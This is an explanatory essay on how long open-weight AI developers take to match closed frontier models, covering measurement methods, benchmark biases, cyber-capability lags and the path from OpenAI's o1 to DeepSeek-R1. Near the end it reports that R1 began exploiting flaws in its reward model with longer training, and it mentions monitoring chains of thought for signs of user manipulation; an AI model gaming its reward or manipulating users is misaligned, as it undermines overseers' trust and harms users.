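# Replication lag at the AI frontier and what it shows about where know-how resides

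## What is being timed, and how a delay could reveal know-how

On 12 September 2024 the American company OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, in a post called *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The post did not explain how to build such a model. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) released R1, which anyone could download and which performed on par with o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

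A replication lag is the time from one group's public demonstration of a result to the first match by another group. Such lags bear on the question of where the know-how behind AI advances resides. "Know-how" here means whatever a group needs, beyond money and hardware, to produce a result reliably. A frontier lab (a developer whose best models are at or near the highest capability available at the time) clearly has some know-how. But if others can catch up in four months without instructions, it is less clear how much the lab has that they lack.

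### How a language model gets made

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers run trillions of tokens through the network and adjust the weights after each batch to improve its predictions. DeepSeek pretrained V3, the model R1 was built on, on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly but is not yet very good at following instructions.

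Later training fixes that. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries answers and training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a simple version, which they applied directly to the base model to make R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program checks each final answer against the known one. Each answer's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a right answer gets about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6, so the model shifts towards whatever the four had in common. Although nobody supplied the reasoning,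 the model's chains of working grew longer over the run, and its score on AIME 2024, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A language model that has learned to write a long chain of working before it answers is called a reasoning model.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual estimate, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also uses, is

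C ≈ 6NT

where N is the number of parameters active on each token and T the number of tokens processed. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so its pretraining comes to about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. RL needs extra terms in the sum, because the model has to write its answers before training can learn from them. Compute efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute.

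R1 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters, but the data and the training code may stay private. A group with the weights can run and modify the model without knowing how to make another.

### Three places to look

A developer needs extensive data, specialised labour and a great deal of computing to build a leading system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. This does not show which of the three ingredients is hard to obtain.

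Published ideas may contain nearly everything a group needs, and the missing details may become findable once somebody has shown that the thing can be done. Another possibility is that ideas and skill are common enough that groups differ mainly in how many chips they can run. Since know-how as defined above excludes hardware, this second view implies that know-how is not the scarce part. A third possibility is that the ability lies in the engineering practice of particular teams and institutions, which includes knowing which settings matter, how to keep a run on thousands of chips from collapsing, and when to give up on an experiment.

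The word "practice" covers both tacit knowledge and unreported details. Tacit knowledge is skill that its holders cannot fully put into words and that others usually acquire by working with them. An unreported detail is a setting or step that somebody could have written down but left out, by choice or by oversight. In the R1 paper, for example, Guo and colleagues say that the clip ratio, which limits how strongly a single update can push the model, plays a crucial role, because performance suffers if it is too low and training may become unstable if it is too high. They report using a value of 10. Had they left that out, it would have been an unreported detail that one sentence could have supplied. A feel for which setting to suspect when a run goes wrong is closer to tacit knowledge, and probably can't be conveyed in a sentence.

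Statistical work can partly separate the three places. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens and Fischl-Lanzoni (2026) separate the effects of compute, progress shared by all developers, and each developer's own advantage, and they attribute 14–18% of performance differences between models to the company. But their company effect includes fine-tuning strategies, good datasets, stronger models used as teachers, and engineering excellence, some of which a departing employee could write down on a sheet of paper and take with them.

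### Four things that go by the name of replication

The length of a lag can change threefold depending on what counts as a match. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traced what happened after OpenAI published GPT-3, then its leading language model, in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 on purpose, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months. The study counts a model as a "replication" only if it has an identical architecture, is trained from scratch, and comes within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. By that standard, nobody outside OpenAI could call R1 a replication of o1, because they can't compare the architectures. In everyday usage, the word is looser and covers four quite different feats.

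The simplest kind of replication is following a published recipe. The R1 paper gives the learning rate, the number of answers per question, the number of training steps and many other details, so a group with a suitable base model and enough chips can try it. If the attempt works, the text contained what a competent reader needed. Failure despite adequate compute may mean that the group lacked tacit knowledge or a detail the paper left out.

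Reconstructing an unpublished method from hints takes more know-how than reimplementing a published one. OpenAI disclosed that it trained o1 with large-scale RL on the model's chain of thought, and that o1's scores rose with both more RL and more time spent thinking. It didn't publish the algorithm, and it hid the raw chains of thought from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. A group that matches o1's results from these hints has shown that it could work out the missing parts, but not that it used the same method as OpenAI.

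Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, avoids most of the difficulty. DeepSeek did this with its own model, fine-tuning existing open models on some 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from an intermediate version of R1. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the resulting 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, against 79.8% for R1 itself. Such a result shows that the follower could get the stronger model's answers, but it is weak evidence that the follower could have built the stronger model. The line between distillation and ordinary pretraining is also unclear. Guo and colleagues say that they did not deliberately include synthetic data in V3's pretraining, but that some of the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

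Last, a group may reach the same test score by any route. Lag figures mostly have to rest on this measure, since scores are what both sides publish. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47.0%. Whether DeepSeek had matched o1 by January 2025 therefore depends on the test. A private benchmark is a stricter test because its questions are unpublished, so developers cannot train on them. Even there, an equal score shows that others can reach the same level but doesn't show how they did it.

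### The parts of a lag

A follower has to notice the result, work out a method, build the software and data, run the training, and release the model. The lag is the total time these steps take, less any overlap.

Noticing a breakthrough includes being convinced that it matters. In the GPT-3 case, Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips. They seem to have lacked the insight into how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough shows others that they can do it too, so they put the effort in.

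The training can be short. The RL run for R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, and the run for R1 took about 80 more, together less than 12 of the 130 days. But DeepSeek had already tried the approach on a smaller model, and it started from V3, which had taken nearly two months to pretrain on 2,048 GPUs. Epoch AI assumes a new training run would take about three months even if the follower knew everything on the first day. How far a real case falls below that depends largely on whether the follower already has a suitable base model.

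Working out the method is the part outsiders see least. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* notes that the often-repeated figure of $5.576 million for training V3 leaves out all the earlier research and trial experiments. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Working out the method therefore also takes compute, and more chips would shorten it.

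Release dates add noise to both the start and the end of a measured lag. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months sooner. Timing a replication of o1 also requires choosing which version it has to match. In September 2024 OpenAI published o1's scores but let the public use only an early version, o1-preview, which scored 44.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 74.4% for o1.

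Only the total lag is public, so two groups can show the same lag for opposite reasons. The groups and numbers in this table are invented.

| Part of the lag (days) | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the result | 5 | 5 |
| Working out the method | 10 | 60 |
| Building software and data | 10 | 35 |
| Running the training | 85 | 10 |
| Releasing | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 120 |

Alder understood almost at once what to do, then waited for training to finish on a small cluster of chips. Birch had chips to spare but spent three months finding a method and getting it to run. If both had four times the chips and training time fell in proportion, Alder's lag would drop to about 56 days and Birch's only to about 112. If the original lab had instead published its method in full, so that working it out took no time, Alder would finish in 110 days and Birch in 60. Birch would still need its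 35 days of building, and the table doesn't show whether that time went to routine programming or to acquiring skills that the original team had but never wrote down.

### The basic inference and its premises

People infer from cases like R1 that a short lag means little hidden know-how. If a result needs know-how that was not public, and the follower started without it, then the lag is an upper bound on how long the follower took to acquire it, because the follower had to do everything else in that time too. If the whole job took four months, acquiring the know-how took less than four months. But a long lag does not by itself mean that there was much to know, since Alder took 120 days and had hardly anything to find out.

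For the short-lag inference to go through, several things have to be true that a pair of dates does not establish:

1. The follower's work began with the announcement and not before it.
2. The follower started without the know-how in question. It had not built it up in earlier projects of its own, and nobody brought it over from the original team.
3. The follower built the ability itself and did not take it from the original model's outputs.
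4. Equal scores on the chosen tests stand for equal ability, and the follower could produce the result again.
5. The follower did not have so much compute that brute trial and error could stand in for knowing what to do.
6. The first group to match is a fair guide to the others. A lag records the fastest time among all who tried, and the slow and failed attempts leave no mark on it.
7. Calendar time is a reasonable measure of know-how, even though four months of a large expert team's work may contain decades of individual labour.
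8. Matching a result takes the same know-how as producing it first, when nobody yet knew that it would work.

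## How long the lags have been

Researchers have mostly measured how long the best open-weight model takes to match a score already reached by a closed model (one whose weights are private). Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so the dates and scores are easy to get. This measure approximates replication lag, but it can be too long if another closed developer matches a breakthrough months before any open model does. It can also be too short if a frontier lab releases the open model itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, since the match then did not come from an outside group.

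### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores about 158. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by four months and by an average of 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

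Epoch AI's four-month figure is the average of the lags it calculated for each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than that open model. The lag is the number of days since that date.

An ECI score is an estimate that would have come out a little differently with a different mix of tests, so Epoch AI uses a technique called bootstrapping to judge whether the difference between two scores is "significant". It repeatedly resamples its benchmark results at random, with repeats allowed, and refits the index to each sample. If the open model beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up.

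The 5% rule is generous, since an open model that loses 19 refits out of 20 still counts as level. If Epoch AI instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the average lag would grow to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6, with a margin of error from 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so under the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was at least 153 days behind on the day it came out. Under the 5% rule, the 1.9-point deficit may well count as noise, and the look-back can then stop at a later and better closed model, which shortens the lag. A model also counts as caught up more easily under this rule if its score is noisier.

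For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had reported an average lag of about three months (more exactly 3.5, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3). Epoch AI plotted the best open and best closed scores as two lines and averaged the horizontal distance between them over score levels, whereas the later study averaged over days. Both studies counted a statistically insignificant deficit as a match. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, therefore matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 128 points against 130, and stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Individual lags varied widely, and DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch GPT-4. Since four months is well inside the earlier interval, the rise from three to four is weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind.

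Both averages are shorter than Epoch AI's first estimate. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a 2024 report by the group put the lag at about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

### Counting back from each open model

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives lags for single models in days. It uses scores from the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, because the company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from version to version, which makes old and new models hard to compare. Each open model's lag runs from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the day the open model's weights became public.

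| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

An open model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days between. Epoch AI's daily average includes the days between releases, so it should be longer than an average of release-day lags, other things being equal.

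Measuring the lag up to the publication of a model's weights, rather than its release, also adds a few days in some cases. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to a British and American government assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The later date matters to people who want to run the model themselves, but the earlier one is better for measuring replication because Moonshot had shown what it could do by then.

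Choosing other tests can change a lag far more than this. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. On the benchmarks for the reasoning era, R1 scored 12.1 points below o1, on a scale where 100 is the era's best result. DeepSeek closed that gap only with a revised R1 in May 2025, so the analysis puts the lag at 8.5 months, about twice Raschka's 130 days.

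Estimates of the lag vary even more for Llama 3.1 405B, so a quoted lag means little unless the test is named. Epoch AI put the model level with the frontier, while Raschka puts it 71 days behind. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the early era, it was the first open model to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was by then more than a year old.

### A stopwatch for every threshold

A third method sets a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. R1, for example, crossed several of the thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to cross, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. If the same two models define the lag for several thresholds on one benchmark, the pair counts once.

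A threshold study of 17 benchmarks, with about 110 data points, separates public tests from private ones. By 2026 the lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. In both groups the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two groups share no tests, so the common pattern is unlikely to come from a single benchmark. Counting only Chinese open models changes the lag little after July 2024, which suggests open releases by the American frontier labs do not distort the recent figures much.

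Few benchmarks have scores for every important model, so for each threshold the researchers had to judge whether an untested model would probably have crossed it first, and drop the data point if so. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, made the first round of these decisions, and the researchers overruled it where they thought it too strict. Some of the data from 2023 and 2024 are scores that developers reported for their own models.

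Each lag has an opening date and a closing date, and it matters which one a chart uses. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 can go under September 2024, when the gap opened, or January 2025, when it closed. Plotting by opening date gives a forward-looking gap, and most people want to know how long open models will need to match today's best closed model. Nobody can answer that yet, because the gaps opened by the newest closed models haven't closed. A chart by opening date that left those gaps out would contain, for recent months, only the gaps that had closed quickly, so the lag would seem to shrink towards zero whatever was really happening.

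The threshold study therefore dates each gap by when it closed. This backward-looking gap measures how long the gaps closed by a new open model had lasted, and it allows a fair comparison between years. The drawback is that an old gap counts at its full length when it closes. Kimi K2.5, for example, closed a gap of around ten months on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, although the model itself was less than ten months behind the frontier.

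For this reason, stopwatch lags tend to be longer than look-back lags, even when the scores are identical. On Epoch AI's index, the stopwatch lag at 150 points runs from GPT-5, on 7 August 2025, to Kimi K2.6, 256 days later. The look-back lag for Kimi K2.6 is shorter because it is measured from the first closed model to score above Kimi K2.6's 151.6, which came out after GPT-5. Part of the gap between Epoch AI's four months and the private-benchmark figure of 8 to 10 months therefore comes from how the lag is calculated.

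### Whether the lag is shrinking

From largely the same releases, analysts have concluded that the gap is growing, flat, and halving.

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, applied the look-back method to the Intelligence Index and found that the gap had been shrinking since summer 2024. A straight line fitted to the data put the gap at zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin had little confidence in this projection because the same method, applied to 18 separate benchmarks, gave an average lag of just under 5 months, with almost no trend. On that date, by Raschka's count, the best open model was 93 days behind on the same company's Progress Index.

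Cloutier and colleagues find that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the one before to catch the first closed model. The lag was 8.5 months for o1 and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed. They treat Opus 4.5 as the start of the agent era (agents are models that carry out long tasks with tools). But the size of the drop depends on which model starts the era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the study's own tests, and an open model took 6 months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the lag fell by less than a third. Three eras also provide very few points for a trend.

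Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that they trail closed models by about 4.4 months. It bases this on a fit to data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla estimates that this length is doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the lag would shrink if those rates continued.

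The gap in the threshold study grows from its lowest point, R1, so some growth is not very surprising. The safest reading seems to be a lag of several months, with no firm trend since 2024. This also means that R1, the best-known case of fast replication, was unusually fast, and anyone who generalises from it alone will expect followers to be quicker than they usually are.

### Cyber capability

Governments have tested open models most closely on hacking, because the lag there is roughly how long defenders have before attackers can run an equally capable model without safeguards.

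Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index built for cyber capability. The top open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), matched the score that the closed frontier had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a somewhat shorter lag in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the previous model, GLM-5.2, 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model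 has to attack from start to finish without help. One of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers this second comparison weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it has trouble sustaining long tasks.

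AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). But both institutes tested GLM-5.2 just after the best closed models had improved sharply. On a benchmark that measures how powerful an exploit a model can build from a known flaw, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 57%. AISI warns that the narrower gap between open and closed models doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce that improvement.

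Lags of this length also occur outside hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about 7 months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

### Why the figures differ

Developers can prepare for a public test, sometimes by letting its questions into the training data and more often by building practice tasks that closely resemble it. If open developers do this more than closed ones, public scores make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI considers this plausible and lists it among the reasons its own estimate of the lag may be too low. Cloutier and colleagues, whose composite puts Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5, say they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly for this reason.

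The best direct comparison comes from CAISI (2026), which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro soon after its release in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's own suite, which was fixed in advance and included non-public tests, it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

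CAISI's method resembles the scoring of school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The method estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, weighting five fields equally. On the published scale, where a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a given task, V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999.

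The difference between public and private tests is clear in programming. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Tuning may explain much of that difference, but the tasks also differ, and rewriting a whole program may be harder for open models. The contrast between two and eight months doesn't isolate the effect of tuning either, because a developer can make a model look better by choosing which tests to report, even if it hasn't trained the model for any of them.

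Other errors make the lag look longer. People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to a model's developer, so they often rent an open model from a third-party host that promises to keep no data. A faulty setup at the host can lower the model's scores without anyone noticing. Such faults can't fully explain the gap on private tests, though. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on hardware it controlled, reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check the setup, and still found a lag of eight months.

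Even careful testers may underestimate open models. GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5–10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and AISI says that its own setup probably underestimates open models slightly. Some private tests have also been partly exposed to closed developers. For example, OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If that raised its models' scores, they crossed thresholds too early and the measured lags are too long. Chance also lengthens the measured lags, because the first model to cross a threshold often does so with a lucky score, and most benchmarks give closed models more chances at one by testing more of them.

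The measured lag is too short when leading labs hold back finished models, as both Epoch AI and Raschka acknowledge. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also calculate a gap of 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and public access to Claude Fable 5, assuming Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026. Raschka measures Amazon Ergo's lag of 175 days from the release of Fable 5. If Anthropic already had that level of ability in February, Amazon was closer to 289 days behind.

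That correction matters when comparing what two companies can do, but a replication lag starts at a public demonstration, because nobody can set out to match a result they haven't heard of. A count like Raschka's, which includes only publicly available models, therefore starts too late for models that a lab announces and then withholds. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders of important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that about five months after that announcement, GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. Having the same kind of ability is a looser standard than getting an equal score.

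These biases don't cancel neatly, and nobody has measured most of them. Still, the recent averages nearly all fall between three and ten months, with public tests towards the lower end and hidden ones towards the upper. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a similar range, four to eight months, at the end of 2025. Lags of this length rule out a lead of several years for the closed labs in anything these benchmarks measure, but they also show that open developers haven't caught up.

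All of these figures measure how long the fastest open developer took to match a score. They don't show whether that developer had worked out the method. Finding that out requires looking at what a particular follower did between the two dates.

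## From o1 to open reasoning models, September 2024 to January 2025

### What OpenAI disclosed

In September 2024, anyone who wanted to match o1 could work from a web post, a few sample outputs, and access to o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini. OpenAI said that it had used large-scale RL and that the training was highly data-efficient, and it showed that o1 performed better with more training and more time to think. It also described what o1 had learned to do, such as correcting its own mistakes and trying another approach when the current one fails. In a talk on OpenAI's forum that October, three contributors to the model described its training in much the same general terms.

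OpenAI withheld the algorithm, the training data and the amount of compute. It also didn't say whether it had rewarded correct final answers, sound individual steps, or something else.

OpenAI published several complete chains of thought from o1-preview as examples, but users of the model saw only a summary. OpenAI withheld the full chains partly to protect its competitive advantage. It also hoped to monitor the unedited chains, for instance for signs that a model was manipulating the user, so it did not want to train them to look acceptable. As a result, rivals had little of o1's reasoning to train on.

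Some of the published results could be read as evidence that o1 relied on search, meaning methods that generate many candidate solutions and pick the best. On AIME, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, 83% by majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a "learned scoring function" ranked 1,000 attempts. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI trained o1 further, had it write many programs per problem, and chose 50 to submit, partly with a learned scoring function. This selection raised the score from about 156 points to 213. OpenAI had described these methods as ways of choosing among finished answers, and the 74% on AIME was achieved without them, but a reader could still easily infer that a model for grading solutions was central to o1.

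### The first imitations

The quickest imitations of o1 involved no training. In *Scaling of Search and Learning*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten open attempts to reproduce o1. The earliest may have been g1, a prompt that asks an existing model to reflect on its work and propose several solutions. Thinking Claude was a more elaborate prompt of the same kind. Both could make a model's answers look like o1's, but neither project tested its prompt on reasoning benchmarks.

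Other groups trained models, often with tree search, in which a program extends a partial solution in several directions, estimates how promising each branch is, and concentrates on the better ones. The best-known version, Monte Carlo tree search, had helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the strongest human Go players. Marco-o1 used it to generate training examples, and o1-coder used it to write programs. Some groups also used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Of the ten attempts, five used some form of tree search and three scored individual steps.

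*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an unusually full record of one group's work from 12 September to 8 October 2024, including approaches they tried and set aside. They did not expect to equal o1, and wanted mainly to save others some trial and error.

"O1 Replication Journey" started from eight chains of thought that OpenAI had published. The longest, on a mathematics problem, ran to 18,751 tokens and contained "But" 42 times and "Wait" 14 times. Two doctoral students in mathematics went through o1's reasoning and mapped its structure. The model followed a path, noticed an error and went back, which looked to the researchers like a search through a tree of possible steps. They concluded that a model should learn from the whole exploration, including dead ends, and called this "journey learning". They called ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions "shortcut learning".

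Examples of such exploration were hard to get because people seldom write down their dead ends. Qin and colleagues considered using debates between models and written records of human thinking, but they mainly built the trees themselves. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to write its solutions in numbered steps, then had it propose several possible next steps from each point. With three proposals per point and ten levels, the last level alone would have 59,049 steps, so the group had o1-mini mark each step as right or wrong and extended only a few of the right ones. A program then walked through the tree, taking some wrong turns before returning to the correct path, and recorded all of it. Training on these raw records worked poorly, so the group had GPT-4o rewrite them into smoother prose.

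This produced 327 training examples. For comparison, the group also trained on 327 direct solutions from the same trees. They tested two versions of the model, with different earlier fine-tuning, on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset.

| Earlier fine-tuning data | After shortcut learning | After journey learning |
|---|---|---|
| Abel | 38.6% | 47.0% |
| PRM800K | 34.8% | 42.8% |

The gain is about 40 problems out of 500 in each case, which is a lot for 327 examples. Qin and colleagues called journey learning the most crucial part of o1 that they had decoded. But OpenAI reported that o1-preview scored 85.5% on MATH, far above even the better of these small models. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of showing mistakes, because the long examples contained text from GPT-4o and relied on o1-mini's judgement of each step. Further training on pairs of right and wrong answers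 added only 0.2 points to one model and 1.2 to the other. The group acknowledged that it lacked evidence to say whether o1 worked this way. It also left most of the RL, the one technique OpenAI had named, for later.

### What outsiders believed by December

Zeng and colleagues, from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reviewed other people's attempts to reproduce o1. They also set out a complete guess at how OpenAI had made it, with reasons for each part.

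Qin and colleagues thought that OpenAI had probably used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, for mathematics and programming. A correct final answer can rest on a faulty step, and a single reward at the end of a long chain gives little information about which steps earned it. OpenAI's own research gave some support to this guess. In 2023 the company had published PRM800K, a large set of human grades for individual steps in mathematical solutions, and Qin and colleagues used it as training data.

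They also expected that OpenAI had used search during training, because search finds better solutions than asking the model for an answer and so gives it better examples to learn from. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, had improved in this way, by alternating between searching for good moves and learning to play them. They guessed that the model first learned by imitating the best solutions found. When that stopped helping, OpenAI would have switched to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual RL algorithm for language models, or to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

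Zeng and colleagues' account of o1 partly matches what DeepSeek later built. They put RL at the centre, and they thought the trained model worked through a single line of reasoning and revised it along the way, without searching a tree. One sentence of their paper describes the algorithm DeepSeek would use as a way to reduce PPO's memory use, but they did not choose it for their reconstruction of o1.

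### What DeepSeek did

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by repeatedly sampling 16 answers to a question, giving each a reward, and shifting the model towards those that beat the group's average. It left out the process reward model, the tree search and the initial imitation.

The reward rules in *DeepSeek-R1* are simple. In mathematics, the model has to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program can check it. In programming, a compiler and test cases check the answer. A second reward, with equal weight, is for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because they are hard to check automatically.

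The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores answer i in a group of G answers as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the answer's reward, std is the standard deviation, and A_i is called the advantage. Suppose that all 16 answers keep to the format, so that they differ only in whether they are right. The format reward then drops out, because adding the same amount to every reward changes neither the differences from the mean nor the spread.

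| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success on a hard question therefore has a large effect on training, as does a rare mistake on an easy one. When the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them because they all score the same. So the method can only work if the starting model already solves some of the questions some of the time.

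The same advantage applies to every token in an answer, whether the step is good or bad. Zeng and colleagues favoured step-by-step rewards because of this weakness, while DeepSeek essentially made up for it by using a great many examples. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Across that many answers, a habit such as checking a calculation appears more often in the right ones than in the wrong ones, so it gradually becomes more common. The clip ratio and a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model keep the updates from going too far. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

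PPO, by contrast, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict from a half-written answer how much reward it will earn. This is hard when the model may later correct a mistake. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and compute. But the choice of algorithm may have mattered less than it seems. When DeepSeek compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but nearly caught up with it at 1.0. An outside group with the right general idea could have kept the default and got a discouraging result.

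This loop alone raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in the model's reasoning and found that they increased five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. So the backtracking that Qin and colleagues had built into their examples by hand appeared without any such examples in the RL stage. However, DeepSeek notes that the base model had already seen a large amount of mathematics and code, including many reasoning traces, which let it produce plausible attempts for RL to select from.

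R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it wrote poorly on general topics. The released R1 came from a longer process:

- DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, which it had made by cleaning up R1-Zero's own reasoning.
- It then ran RL again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
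- It fine-tuned the base model on the same 800,000 examples that it used for distillation, most of which the model from the previous stage had written.
- A last round of RL mixed the rule-based rewards with reward models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety data only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model began to exploit flaws in the reward.

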